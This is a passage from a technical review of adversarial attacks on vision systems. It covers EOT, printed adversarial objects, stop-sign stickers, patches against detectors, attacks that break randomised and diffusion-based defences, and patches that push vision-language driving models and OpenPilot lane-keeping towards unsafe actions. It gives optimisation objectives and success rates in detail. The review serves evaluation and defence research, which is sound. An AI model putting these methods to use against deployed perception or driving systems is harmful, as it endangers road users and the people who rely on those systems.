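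Rendered models were harder to attack than flat images. Athalye and colleagues downloaded ten models, including a barrel, a sofa and a taxi, and paired each with 20 random target labels. They tested each of the resulting 200 textures in 100 random poses. The average success rate was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points and a long tail of textures that failed in many poses. The average colour change per pixel was about 100 times as large as for the flat images. For each texture, they tried four strengths of the similarity penalty and looked for one that kept success above 90% in a separate set of poses. Since the final average is below 90%, some textures probably fell short of that threshold at every strength.

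The printed objects were a turtle with the target label "rifle" and a baseball with the target label "espresso". Athalye and colleagues took 100 photographs of each while walking around it and moving the camera up and down. They note that these viewpoints were not random, unlike those in the renderings.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
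| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the incorrect labels other than the target were similar to it, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

This is good evidence that a single pattern can stay adversarial across many views, including real photographs. It is weaker evidence of how often printed objects succeed, because only two were tested and their success rates differ by 23 points. The 82% rate also depends on where the photographer walked, so the rate for a camera passing on one side could be much higher or lower. The search also covered a narrow range of distances. Moving from 3.0 to 2.5 makes an object look about a fifth larger, whereas a sign looks ten times larger to a car's camera as the car approaches from 50 metres to 5.

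### Photographs in place of simulated views

An attacker can also optimise over photographs. In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that fooled face-recognition networks. They optimised each pattern over a set of photographs of the person who would wear it. At every step, they randomly shifted the frames by up to 3 pixels and rotated them by up to 4 degrees. EOT later used similar random changes over wider ranges.

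They confined the pattern to the frames partly because subtle changes would not survive printing. A digital perturbation spread over the whole face changed each pixel by 1.7 levels on average, while printing and scanning introduced an average error of 22.9 levels.

Three of the researchers then wore the printed frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. Two networks failed to recognise them in 80% to 100% of photographs, although one wearer needed larger frames to fool one of the networks. Impersonating a specific person was less reliable, working in at least 88% of photographs in four of six attempts but in only about 16% in the other two. When the researchers accepted a match only above a minimum confidence, the two weak attempts failed completely and one of the strong ones fell from 88% to 48%. Counting wrong labels can therefore overstate success against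 a system that also checks confidence.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, combined photographs with simulated transformations. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), produced stop signs of the kind that Lu and colleagues tested on detectors. It solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \|M\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS}(\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\big[J(x_i + T_i(M\delta),\, y_t)\big]$$

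Here $x_i$ is a photograph of the sign, or a copy with a random crop, brightness change or distortion. The pattern is $\delta$, and the mask $M$ confines it to chosen parts of the sign. The function $T_i$ gives the pattern the same position and angle as the sign in photograph $i$. $\mathrm{NPS}$, a penalty from the eyeglass work, is large for colours that the printer can't reproduce. The last term is an average over views, as in EOT, but many of the views are real photographs.

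Eykholt and colleagues tested patterns designed to make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They attacked two small traffic-sign classifiers that they had built themselves. They photographed each pattern from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and at up to 60 degrees.

| Pattern | Classifier trained on | Target label in photographs | Target label in frames filmed from a car |
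|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | US signs | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 10 of 15 | – |
| Abstract black and white stickers | US signs | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German signs, with US stop signs | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

A perfect score on 15 photographs is limited evidence that a pattern works reliably. If views were independent, a pattern that works in only 82% of them would still succeed in all 15 about one time in 20.

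The filmed tests have more views, but they were open loop, because a person drove the car whatever the classifier's output was. Eykholt and colleagues drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, classified every tenth frame and cropped each image to the sign by hand. When they later replaced the hand-cropping with partly random crops, the abstract stickers produced the target label in an average of 70% of images on the first classifier and 60% on the second. The classifiers still misclassified the sign in at least 90% of images, which may be enough to cause harm.

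Eykholt and colleagues argued that the simulated transformations used by Athalye and colleagues can miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues objected that taking and preparing many photographs for every attack, as Eykholt's method requires, is laborious. They also saw no clear way to extend that method to solid objects, because there is no simple rule for how a new texture would look in an existing photograph. Neither group tried both methods on the same object, so their success rates can't be used to tell which works better. Some later work combines the two by reconstructing an object or scene from photographs and then rendering random views of it.

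### Patches for any scene, and the first attacks on detectors

The turtle and the stop signs were each a single altered object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used EOT to make a printed patch that works in any scene. They solved

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P(y_t \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

where $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into the photograph $x$ at location $l$, after a random rotation and change of size $t$. Averaging over photographs as well as transformations stops the patch from depending on a particular background. There is also no limit on how far its pixels can change, so it can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes.

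Brown and colleagues optimised patches to make five ImageNet classifiers predict "toaster". They tested each patch size by pasting the patch at random places in 400 images. A patch optimised on four of the classifiers could also fool the fifth, and all the optimised patches were far more effective than a picture of a real toaster. They also made less conspicuous versions that kept much of the effect, for example by making the patch resemble a tie-dye pattern.

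There is much less evidence for the printed patch. In the main example, a classifier classified a photograph of a tabletop as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. A third-party image-recognition app was harder to fool, and the patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

These results do not carry over directly to detectors. A classifier assigns one label to the whole picture, so a patch can determine that label by being more striking than everything else. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to report a toaster where the patch was and still detect the other objects. Hiding an object from a detector, or changing its label, therefore needs a different objective.

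Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, worked out such an objective for Faster R-CNN. This detector first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. Several regions can cover the same stop sign, and the attack has to change the label in all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore minimised the average loss over the $m$ proposed regions:

$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i(x, t, x')\Big] + c\,\|x' - x_o\|_2^2$$

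Here $x'$ is the altered sign, $x_o$ the original, $x$ a random background and $t$ a random shift, rotation or change of size. $L_i$ is low when the detector gives region $i$ the target label, and $c$ sets how closely the sign must resemble the original. The step in which the detector discards overlapping regions has no usable gradient, so at each iteration Chen and colleagues ran it normally, then treated the remaining regions as fixed while they computed the gradient.

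Chen and colleagues changed only the red part of the sign and left the white letters alone, so that they could use a stronger pattern and people could still read the sign. For each of three aims ("person", "sports ball" and any wrong answer), they made one sign with a strong pattern and one with a weaker pattern. An attack counted as a success in a photograph only if the target label had the detector's highest confidence. The strong "person" sign succeeded in 87% of indoor photographs taken from 5 to 40 feet away. This is probably 13 of 15 photographs, because the set-up followed that of the earlier sticker tests.

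They also filmed the signs from an approaching car, and the detector consistently misclassified them as other objects. As in the sticker tests, the detector's output did not affect the car. These errors largely answered the doubts that Lu and colleagues had raised in 2017 about attacks on detectors. In their 2019 survey, Wiyatno and colleagues list the EOT attack on Faster R-CNN as evidence that detectors are vulnerable.

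### From new views to new models

All these attacks worked best when the attacker could compute gradients through the target. Later work has focused on models the attacker has never seen. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, describe EOT and differentiable rendering as "relatively mature" solutions to changes in viewpoint and lighting, and regard transfer between models as the harder problem.

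An adversarial texture can fool one classifier from almost every viewpoint but rarely fool others. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, attacked the classifier ResNet-101 with 100 textured objects and tested them from random viewpoints. When they optimised the colour of each point on the surface separately, ResNet-101 gave the target label in 99.9% of views, but ten other classifiers gave it in only 0.8% to 8.7%.

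Their own method, TT3D, reconstructs the object from a few photographs with a neural network that computes the colour at each point. It then optimises the network's parameters rather than the colours themselves, and moves the points of the surface slightly. Success fell to 89.0% on ResNet-101 but rose to between 52% and 89% on the other ten classifiers. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, because optimising each colour separately lets the search exploit peculiarities of a single model.

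The attack's success also depended on the renderer. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate on ResNet-101 of 83.9% when they rendered the finished objects in Blender and 60.7% when they used MeshLab. The viewpoints were random with both renderers, so much of the drop probably came from differences in how the programs draw the same surface.

For the physical test, they printed ten objects optimised on ResNet-101 and ten optimised on DenseNet-121. They circled each object with a phone for about 20 seconds in front of three backgrounds, which gave roughly 200 frames per circle. The attacked model gave the target label in 76% to 92% of frames, depending on the model and background. This is a much better sample than the turtle and the baseball because it covers 20 objects and a full circle around each. But an average over the circle can hide a side from which the attack always fails.

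Liu and colleagues measured how the success of patterns covering a whole vehicle varied with viewing direction. They optimised a pattern on four detectors at once, using 60 locations in the CARLA simulator with four kinds of light, distances from 5 to 40 metres and views from all sides. They counted an attack as successful when the detector's confidence fell below 50%. At 20 new locations, the success rate was 77% on those four detectors, 82% on other convolutional networks and 80% on other vision transformers. All the methods they compared were less effective from the side at low camera angles than from the front, the rear or above, although theirs declined the least. A vehicle crossing in front of a camera would show mostly its side, so the attack's success rate could be well below the average in that case.

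They repeated the test with a printed film on a 1:18 model car, and the success rate fell to between 66% and 73%, which they attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. The test with a model car covers the effects of printing, light and the camera, but it may not reproduce the reflections and viewing distances of a full-size vehicle.

### How much the random transformations contribute

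Few of these experiments isolate the effect of EOT. The clearest comparison is the 2017 test of plain PGD against EOT on the cat picture, which used one image and one kind of transformation. Athalye and colleagues changed both the ranges and the objects between their three tests, so the fall from 96.4% to 83.4% can't be attributed to the wider range of views alone.

Liu and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time. One part, which is close to an additional transformation, hides random blocks of the pattern before each rendering, as a passing object might. Removing it lowered success in the simulator by 6 to 7 points, and removing the penalty on abrupt colour changes lowered it by 13 to 14. They kept the variation in view and light throughout, so the first comparison measures the value of adding occlusion to an attack that already averages over views.

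Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, compared attacks with and without random transformations, but only on digital images. They optimised the images on ResNet-50 and tested them on ConViT, a vision transformer that they had not used in the attack.

| Random transformation during the search | Success on ConViT |
|---|---|
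| None | 13.7% |
| Elastic distortion | 23.0% |
| Smooth bending (thin plate splines) | 37.5% |
| Affine: shifting, rotating, stretching and slanting | 41.3% |
| Perspective, as when a flat picture turns away from the viewer | 49.3% |

Liang and colleagues tested how well the attack transferred to a new model, rather than to new views of a printed object. The result suggests that random transformations also help the attacker by making the search less dependent on the details of one model. More flexible transformations did not always help. Both kinds of warping did worse than the simpler affine changes, although warping can bend straight lines and perspective cannot. Liang and colleagues suspect that warping disturbs the directions of the gradients.

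Averaging over transformations may improve transfer less when the attacker wants a particular label. Liang and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, whereas Huang and colleagues required one chosen label. Huang and colleagues' separately coloured objects almost never transferred, even though the search had averaged over random viewpoints.

### When a missed detection matters

An attack's success rate against a detector also depends on what counts as a miss. Tests usually count a detector's box as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, point out that a patch can succeed under this rule when the detector still finds the pedestrian but draws a box around only the upper body or splits the person into several small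 boxes. They argue that a car would still stop in these cases, so they count a person as hidden only if no box touches that person.

The stricter rule can greatly change the measured success rate. Cao and colleagues tested an earlier patch designed to transfer between detectors, in a version optimised on YOLOv2. It hid 52% of people from YOLOv3 by the usual measure, but succeeded in only 36% of images under the stricter rule. Their own patch succeeded in 50% of images under that rule.

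The new measure is more lenient in one respect, because it counts an image as a success if even one person in it is completely hidden, which gives the patch several chances in a crowded street. On one set of driving images, a version of the earlier patch optimised on YOLOv3 scored 64% by the new measure and 58% by the usual one. Patches can therefore be compared only on the same images and by the same measure.

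The size of people in the images was a further problem. Attackers usually optimise such patches on photographs about 600 pixels wide, in which people fill much of the frame, but the driving images were 1,200 to 1,900 pixels wide and the people in them relatively small. Cao and colleagues added wide borders to half of the training images so that people took up less of each frame, which in effect adds smaller apparent sizes to $T$. With the borders and a new loss that also accounts for the box's position, average success over seven sets of driving images rose from 36% to 48% for patches optimised on YOLOv2. The comparison changes both at once, so it doesn't show how much the wider range of sizes contributed.

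The argument for the strict measure assumes that the car will brake for any box that touches a pedestrian. Whether it does depends on how the tracker handles a small or flickering box and on when the controller applies the brakes. Cao and colleagues did not test this assumption, because they scored single images without a tracker or a controller.

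## Experiments on systems with random or non-differentiable parts

The printed objects described so far mostly had to fool undefended classifiers and detectors. Some classifiers are harder to attack because their designers deliberately added random or non-differentiable steps. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tests nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unusable. Using EOT, BPDA and related techniques, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated six of these completely and one partially.

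### Classifiers with built-in obstacles

In these tests the attacker knew how each defence worked and how likely each random choice was, but not which choices the defence would make on a given image. The "before" column gives the classifier's accuracy under the attacks its designers had tried. The rows use different datasets and perturbation limits, so they can't be ranked.

| Defence | Obstacle | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
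|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | Random | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| Randomly switching off units in the network | Random | EOT | – | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | Non-differentiable | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, trained on adversarial examples | Non-differentiable | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | Very long computation | BPDA | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Internal optimisation loop | BPDA | 70% or more | 55% |
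| Five image transformations | Random, non-differentiable or both | EOT, BPDA or both | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% for the strongest |

Random resizing enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and pads it to 331, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The defence's designers had optimised an attack over a small fixed set of combinations and dismissed an attack on many more as computationally impossible. EOT samples combinations instead of covering them all. It reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten trials. The fixed set had failed for the same reason as the five fixed zoom levels in the cat experiment.

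The original test of the defence that switches off units used a single gradient step, computed from one random draw. Averaging the gradient over ten draws at each step reduced accuracy to 0%, or to just under 10% if an attack counts as successful only when it works in ten out of ten trials.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter pixels. BPDA kept the encoding's step functions in the forward pass and replaced them with ramps in the backward pass. A classifier that the encoding's designers had also trained on adversarial examples kept 30% accuracy under this attack, compared with about 50% for the same kind of training without the encoding. The encoding therefore lowered accuracy under attack, probably because the training examples came from a weak attack.

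Adversarial examples copied from another model had reduced the trained classifier's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack had reduced it only to 80%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who knows more should not do worse, so the gradient had to be at fault. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list other signs of this fault: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, random search finds examples that gradient descent misses, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.

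Defense-GAN resisted attack best. It replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce, and searches for that image by gradient descent. Adversarial examples exist among the images the network can produce, and a perfect search would leave them unchanged. The actual search is imperfect and changes them slightly, so many of them no longer fool the classifier. This accounts for part of the defence's 55% accuracy under attack.

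The five image transformations give the clearest comparison of the attack methods because they came from one paper. EOT alone defeated random cropping and rescaling. BPDA, with the identity function as its substitute, defeated JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of colour levels. The other two transformations required both methods. One drops random pixels and fills in the gaps, and the other rebuilds the image from small pieces of clean images. Among the study's remaining defences, ordinary high-confidence adversarial examples evaded a detection score, while the claims of the two defences that relied only on adversarial training held up.

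These experiments were all digital. The attacker could set every pixel exactly and run the defence as often as needed, which is not possible with somebody else's camera.

### How many samples a random defence needs

Recent random defences take much more computing power to test. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to an image, rebuilds the image with a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise in many small steps), and then classifies the result. *DiffAttack* (2023) names three obstacles for an attacker: the randomness, the memory needed to differentiate through the many steps, and gradients that vanish or explode. Early tests often used approximate gradients to save memory. Lee and Kim (2023) questioned this practice in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites evidence that the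 approximations had made purification look safer than it was.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients instead. Their program stores only the image and the random noise at each step, then recomputes the steps one at a time during the backward pass. It must reuse the stored noise because fresh noise would give the gradient of a different run. The attack averaged over 20 random runs for each update and could change each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 levels out of 255.

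Testing an attack on a random defence requires two sample counts, one for estimating the gradient and one for scoring the finished image. Du and colleagues scored each image either from a single run of the purifier or from the average output of 50 runs, and rescored *DiffAttack*'s images the same way.

| Purifier | Attack | Accuracy, 1 run | Accuracy, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion | Exact gradient | 45.7% | 42.8% |
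| Continuous diffusion | *DiffAttack* | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| Discrete diffusion | Exact gradient | 40.2% | 35.3% |
| Discrete diffusion | *DiffAttack* | 64.7% | 67.7% |

Taking a majority vote over more runs makes the strong attack look stronger and the weak one look weaker, because it pushes the score for each image towards the more common result. If the system gets an image right in 60% of runs, the majority of 50 runs is correct about 90% of the time. If it gets the image right in 40% of runs, the majority is correct only about 10% of the time.

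Averaging over 50 runs gives a result that hardly changes when the test is repeated, but it isn't clearly fairer than scoring a single run. Averaging also improves the classifier, raising the continuous purifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 89.0% to 93.3%. Someone who runs the purifier once per image gets the single-run performance.

Checking for success during the attack can count the system's random errors as successes. Suppose the system gets an image right in 95% of runs and the attack has no effect. A tester who checks once after each of 100 steps, and stops at the first wrong answer, will still record a success 99.4% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore save the altered images and score them afterwards in fresh runs.

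The same mistake can also make a defence look too strong. AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks, has a version for random defences that accepts an adversarial example after one wrong answer. If that answer was a fluke, AutoAttack keeps a poor example, which the system then classifies correctly in the final test. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that, as a result, accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under plain PGD with ten EOT samples. The paper proposes running each candidate through the system 20 times and keeping the one the system classifies correctly least often.

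Nobody has established a minimum number of samples for the gradient, and practice varies. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) tests its own defence with 200 attack steps and five samples per step. *ADBM* (2024) uses 200 steps and 20 samples per step, or 4,000 passes through the purifier for every image, and argues that the computation is worthwhile because a test that used less could give a false sense of security. Going from five samples to 20 halves the noise in each gradient, so 20 is a reasonable starting point for purifiers. A sound test would raise the number of steps and the number of samples until the measured accuracy stopped falling or fluctuating.

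More samples do not correct an inaccurate gradient, however. In its designers' tests, the early diffusion purifier DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy against attacks with approximate gradients, but it kept only 42.8% under the exact-gradient attack. Du and colleagues also attacked a purifier built on an energy-based model, another kind of generative network. Earlier attacks using BPDA had made such purifiers look secure, but with exact gradients, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 6.1%. An attacker who has enough compute for the exact gradient should therefore use it instead of BPDA.

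### A real printer and a game engine in the forward pass

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues made an office laser printer and a phone camera part of the attack. At each step they printed the images, photographed the sheet by hand, cropped the photograph and ran the ResNet-50 classifier on it. Because a printer has no true derivative, they used the straight-through estimator to pass the gradient back to the digital file. The test took 113 printouts for six images.

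The table gives the number of images that the classifier still labelled correctly in the photographs after 12 steps of PGD.

| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Ordinary PGD | PGD with the straight-through estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 4 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 8 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 16 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The classifier got only five of the six images right before any attack. At a limit of 4, the ordinary attack reduced that to three and the estimator reduced it to zero. A gap of three images is weak evidence on its own. The results at 8 and 16 point the same way, but they come from the same six images. The estimator helped one-step attacks less, with no difference at a limit of 2 and a gap of two images at 16.

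The altered files were less effective when Xu and colleagues fed them directly to the classifier. At a limit of 4, it classified three of the six correctly, compared with none for ordinary PGD. The search had evidently adapted the patterns to this printer and camera, so they might work less well with other equipment. The camera also faced the page in every photograph, so the experiment did not test other angles or distances.

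For patches, Xu and colleagues used 20 still scenes from CARLA, each with a rectangular screen that the attacker could fill. In the backward pass, they replaced CARLA's game engine with a simple perspective transformation. They attacked a Faster R-CNN detector trained to find vehicles and pedestrians, and measured its average precision, a score that falls both when the detector misses objects and when it reports objects that aren't there.

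With an ordinary picture on the screen, average precision was 43.3%. An attack without the estimator that could use any colours lowered it only to 38.7% once the engine drew the patch. The same attack with the estimator lowered it to 0%. Even a faint pattern that changed each pixel by at most 8 levels lowered precision to 4.2%. The difference between the attacks with and without the estimator is larger than in the print test, and is consistent with the finding from the defended classifiers that using a substitute on both passes works poorly.

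A detector can score 0% average precision while still finding some vehicles and pedestrians, because the metric counts the most confident detections first and confident false ones can ruin the score. The detector already missed 306 objects with the ordinary picture on the screen, and it missed 476 under the strongest attack. Detections of things that weren't there rose from 15 to 157. The score combines phantom objects and missed pedestrians, which are different failures for a car.

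Xu and colleagues left combining the estimator with EOT to future work. Their experiments therefore show that the estimator can estimate gradients through a printer or a game engine, but not that the resulting patterns would still work when the camera moves.

### Joining two renderers

A perspective transformation can substitute for the engine only if the patch is flat. *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) also uses BPDA, but with a better substitute, a full three-dimensional renderer. Its software, UNDREAM, copies the positions of the object and camera from Unreal Engine into Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer. In each round, Unreal draws the frames, and Mitsuba converts the target model's gradient with respect to those frames into a change to the pattern.

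The main gain is that the object can have any shape, and the demonstrations include a sphere, a bin, a car and an umbrella. With no effective limit on colour changes, PGD reduced a detector's classification accuracy from 100% to 9.5% and its average precision from 100% to 14.3% according to the results table, although the text gives 6.9%. With colour changes of at most 50 levels, average precision was 45.3%. Phute and colleagues did not run a simpler attack on the same scenes, so their results show that the software works but not how much the second renderer adds.

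*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did make such a comparison, but joined the renderers differently. CARLA drew the street and the unpatterned parts of the car. A differentiable renderer drew the patterned parts, EOT varied their brightness and contrast, and a mask was used to paste them into the CARLA picture. The attacker could therefore render all 6,336 CARLA training pictures in advance. The drawback is that CARLA's realistic engine never lights the pattern.

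They optimised the patterns on Faster R-CNN alone, then printed them, stuck them to a 1:20 model car on a turntable and counted the frames in which each of six detectors found the car.

| Detector | Plain car | Differentiable renderer only | Both renderers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 81.8% | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 62.5% | 78.4% | 1.1% |
| SSD | 84.1% | 77.3% | 70.5% |
| DETR | 80.7% | 39.8% | 20.5% |
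| DINO | 58.0% | 31.8% | 12.5% |
| DDQ | 78.4% | 28.4% | 14.8% |

Using both renderers improved the attack against all six detectors, but the gain ranged from 7 to 77 percentage points. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/88, so each probably comes from 88 frames of one small car. How the flat print wrapped around the car mattered about as much as the realistic scenery. When Liu and colleagues kept both renderers but skipped a step that reduces stretching on curved surfaces, Faster R-CNN detected the car in 45.5% of frames.

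### What a moving camera does to these patterns

*ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026), the successor to UNDREAM, makes it possible to test patterns under many more conditions. It combined ten objects, nine kinds of weather and light, five camera paths, three detectors and four attack algorithms, and sampled 100 of the 5,400 possible combinations. In 14 of them, the detector missed the object even without an attack. In 40 of the other 86, the attack reduced average precision to below 50%.

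The attack's success depended most on the kind of object. It succeeded in all eight trials with traffic lights, four of eight with cars, three of ten with stop signs, one of ten with pedestrians and none of ten with fire hydrants. Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise pedestrians and hydrants by their outlines, which a surface pattern can't change. The detector and attack algorithm made no significant difference, though 86 trials are enough to detect only large effects.

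They then tested fixed patterns on one car against DETR, a transformer-based detector. RAUCA is an earlier vehicle pattern, and the random pattern is an unoptimised control. The table gives DETR's average precision at noon in clear weather, and a lower figure means a more effective pattern.

| Camera | Plain car | Random pattern | ALLUDE pattern | RAUCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, raised | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
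| Fixed, in front | 100% | 96% | 33% | 20% |
| Flying over | 89% | 64% | 78% | 55% |
| Close circle | 94% | 70% | 76% | 59% |
| Wide circle | 100% | 95% | 95% | 49% |

The ALLUDE pattern hides the car completely from the raised, fixed camera. With the three moving cameras it does no better than the random pattern, and in two cases slightly worse. An accurate gradient through a realistic scene evidently does not make a pattern work from other viewpoints. The attacker still has to include those viewpoints in $T$, which the software allows. Attacks succeeded in 65% of close circles but only 20% of flyovers in the sampled trials, where Phute and colleagues optimised for each set of conditions separately.

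Phute and colleagues report that, in the weather tests with the raised camera, their optimised pattern kept precision at 0% in all nine conditions. The random pattern kept it at 10% or less in five of them, including night and heavy rain, so only the other four give good evidence that optimisation made the difference.

### Attacks that only query the model

GRAPHITE, the label-only method of Feng and colleagues, estimates its success rate from 100 random transformations, so each estimate requires 100 queries. They tested it on a traffic-sign classifier, using all 1,806 pairings of a sign and a wrong label.

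Before removing parts of the pattern, the full method measures how much each part contributes. Feng and colleagues also tried removing parts in random order, and then reduced the number of transformations to one.

| Version | Average queries | Transformed views in which the attack works | Share of the image altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, 100 transformations | 126,000 | 77.8% | 16.6% |
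| Random order, 100 transformations | 62,100 | 76.4% | 17.2% |
| Random order, 1 transformation | 572 | 19.9% | 11.0% |

The last two rows are among the clearest measurements of the effect of averaging over transformations. Averaging raised the success rate from about 20% to 76% but took about 109 times as many queries. The comparison isn't perfect, since the version with one transformation also altered a smaller area. An older label-only attack shows the same pattern, as its examples worked in only 1.5% of transformed views when they were made without transformations.

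Feng and colleagues printed two of their patterns as stickers for a stop sign and took 210 photographs of each, from 14 positions in three kinds of light. The classifier gave the chosen wrong label in 201 photographs of one and 198 of the other. The success rates in simulated views were lower, at 86% and 79%, probably because the simulated angles and lighting were harsher than most of the real ones. In video from an approaching car, the attacks worked in 39 of 40 frames and 32 of 39. The target was a small classifier that received signs already cropped from the picture, and its output did not control the car.

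*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* applies a similar search to vision-language driving models, which take camera images and describe in words what they see and what the car should do. The study tests three models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in two CARLA scenes, one with a pedestrian crossing the road and one with a barrier beside a highway. The search compares the meaning of the model's answer with that of a chosen unsafe answer, which gives a smooth score even though the output is text.

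For each candidate patch, the attack averaged this score over five randomly transformed images. The models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without a patch. The longest unbroken run of unsafe answers averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, with frames taken half a second apart. The study concludes that requiring agreement over three to five frames would not stop the attack, but did not test such a filter.

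The study reports about 6,000 queries per patch, based on 150 steps with 20 random directions per step and two candidates per direction. This count leaves out the five transformed images for each candidate. If the model had to process each image separately, the total was 30,000 queries.

Either figure is low for a patch with 786,432 colour values. With 20 directions per step, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients would be only about 0.005. The transformations were also mild, with shifts of up to 5 pixels, brightness changes of up to 10% and no change of distance. Since such a weak search had such a high success rate, an unoptimised patch of random noise might have done nearly as well. The study can't rule this out because it compares its patches only with scenes that have no patch, and the random pattern in *ALLUDE* shows that it is a real possibility.

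The models' descriptions also suggest that the patches did more than hide objects. In the pedestrian scene, LeapVAD's output still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames, but recommended accelerating in 68.4%. These percentages add up to 116.6%, so the output must have both mentioned the pedestrian and recommended accelerating in at least 16.6% of frames.

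## Patches optimised for a moving vehicle, tested in replayed and simulated driving

A lane-centring system is hard to attack with a patch because every steering command changes where the camera will be in the next frame. The most detailed study of such an attack is Sato and colleagues' work on the Dirty Road Patch, which mainly targeted version 0.7.0 (December 2019) of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In that version, a neural network finds the lane lines in each camera frame, a planner places a path between them, and a controller chooses the steering angle that best follows the path. The patch lies flat on the road, and its grey pattern resembles dirt.

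### Why one fooled frame hardly moves the car

The steering limit of 1.25 degrees per camera frame explains why fooling OpenPilot's lane detector for one frame moves the car by only about 0.3 millimetres at 45 miles per hour. The detector ran 20 times per second, so the car travels about a metre between frames. If the steering wheel turns 15 times as far as the front wheels, turning it 1.25 degrees makes a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase follow a circle with a radius of about 1.9 kilometres. Over one metre, this moves the car 0.27 millimetres away from a straight line.

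If the next frame also fools the system, the steering angle can grow by another 1.25 degrees, and the car keeps the change of heading it already has. Ignoring tyre slip, the largest possible offset after $n$ fooled frames in a row is about

$$0.3\ \text{mm} \times (1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + n^2)$$

This gives an offset of 12 centimetres after 10 frames, 30 after 14 and 74 after 19. The last four frames add half of the final offset. By then the car has moved and turned, so the frames that contribute most to the offset are the ones that a recording of normal driving represents least accurately.

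### Rebuilding the later frames

Sato and colleagues start from one recorded drive without a patch and work out what the camera would have seen if the patch had moved the car. For each frame, their program does the following:

1. It warps the recorded frame into a bird's-eye view and pastes in the patch.
2. It feeds the previous steering angle into a bicycle model, which gives the car's new position and heading.
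3. It shifts and rotates the bird's-eye view by the difference between this position and the recorded one.
4. It warps the result back to the driver's view, crops it, and runs the lane detector and controller to get the next steering angle.

Seen from above, the road is a flat picture, so when the car drifts sideways, the picture shifts. The shift leaves gaps at the edges of the frame, but the lane detector uses only a crop from the middle, which was still complete in an example with a 1-metre shift and a 10-degree turn. Anything that stands up from the road, such as another vehicle, is distorted. During optimisation, the program also adds random errors to the car's position and heading, so the attack averages over somewhat different vehicle responses.

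### Bending the lane instead of turning the wheel

The controller solves an optimisation problem for every frame, and Sato and colleagues treat it as non-differentiable. They therefore aim at the path that the controller tries to follow. If $\rho_t(d)$ is the sideways position of that path $d$ metres ahead of the car in frame $t$, the surrogate objective is the sum of its slopes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{d} \rho_t'(d)$$

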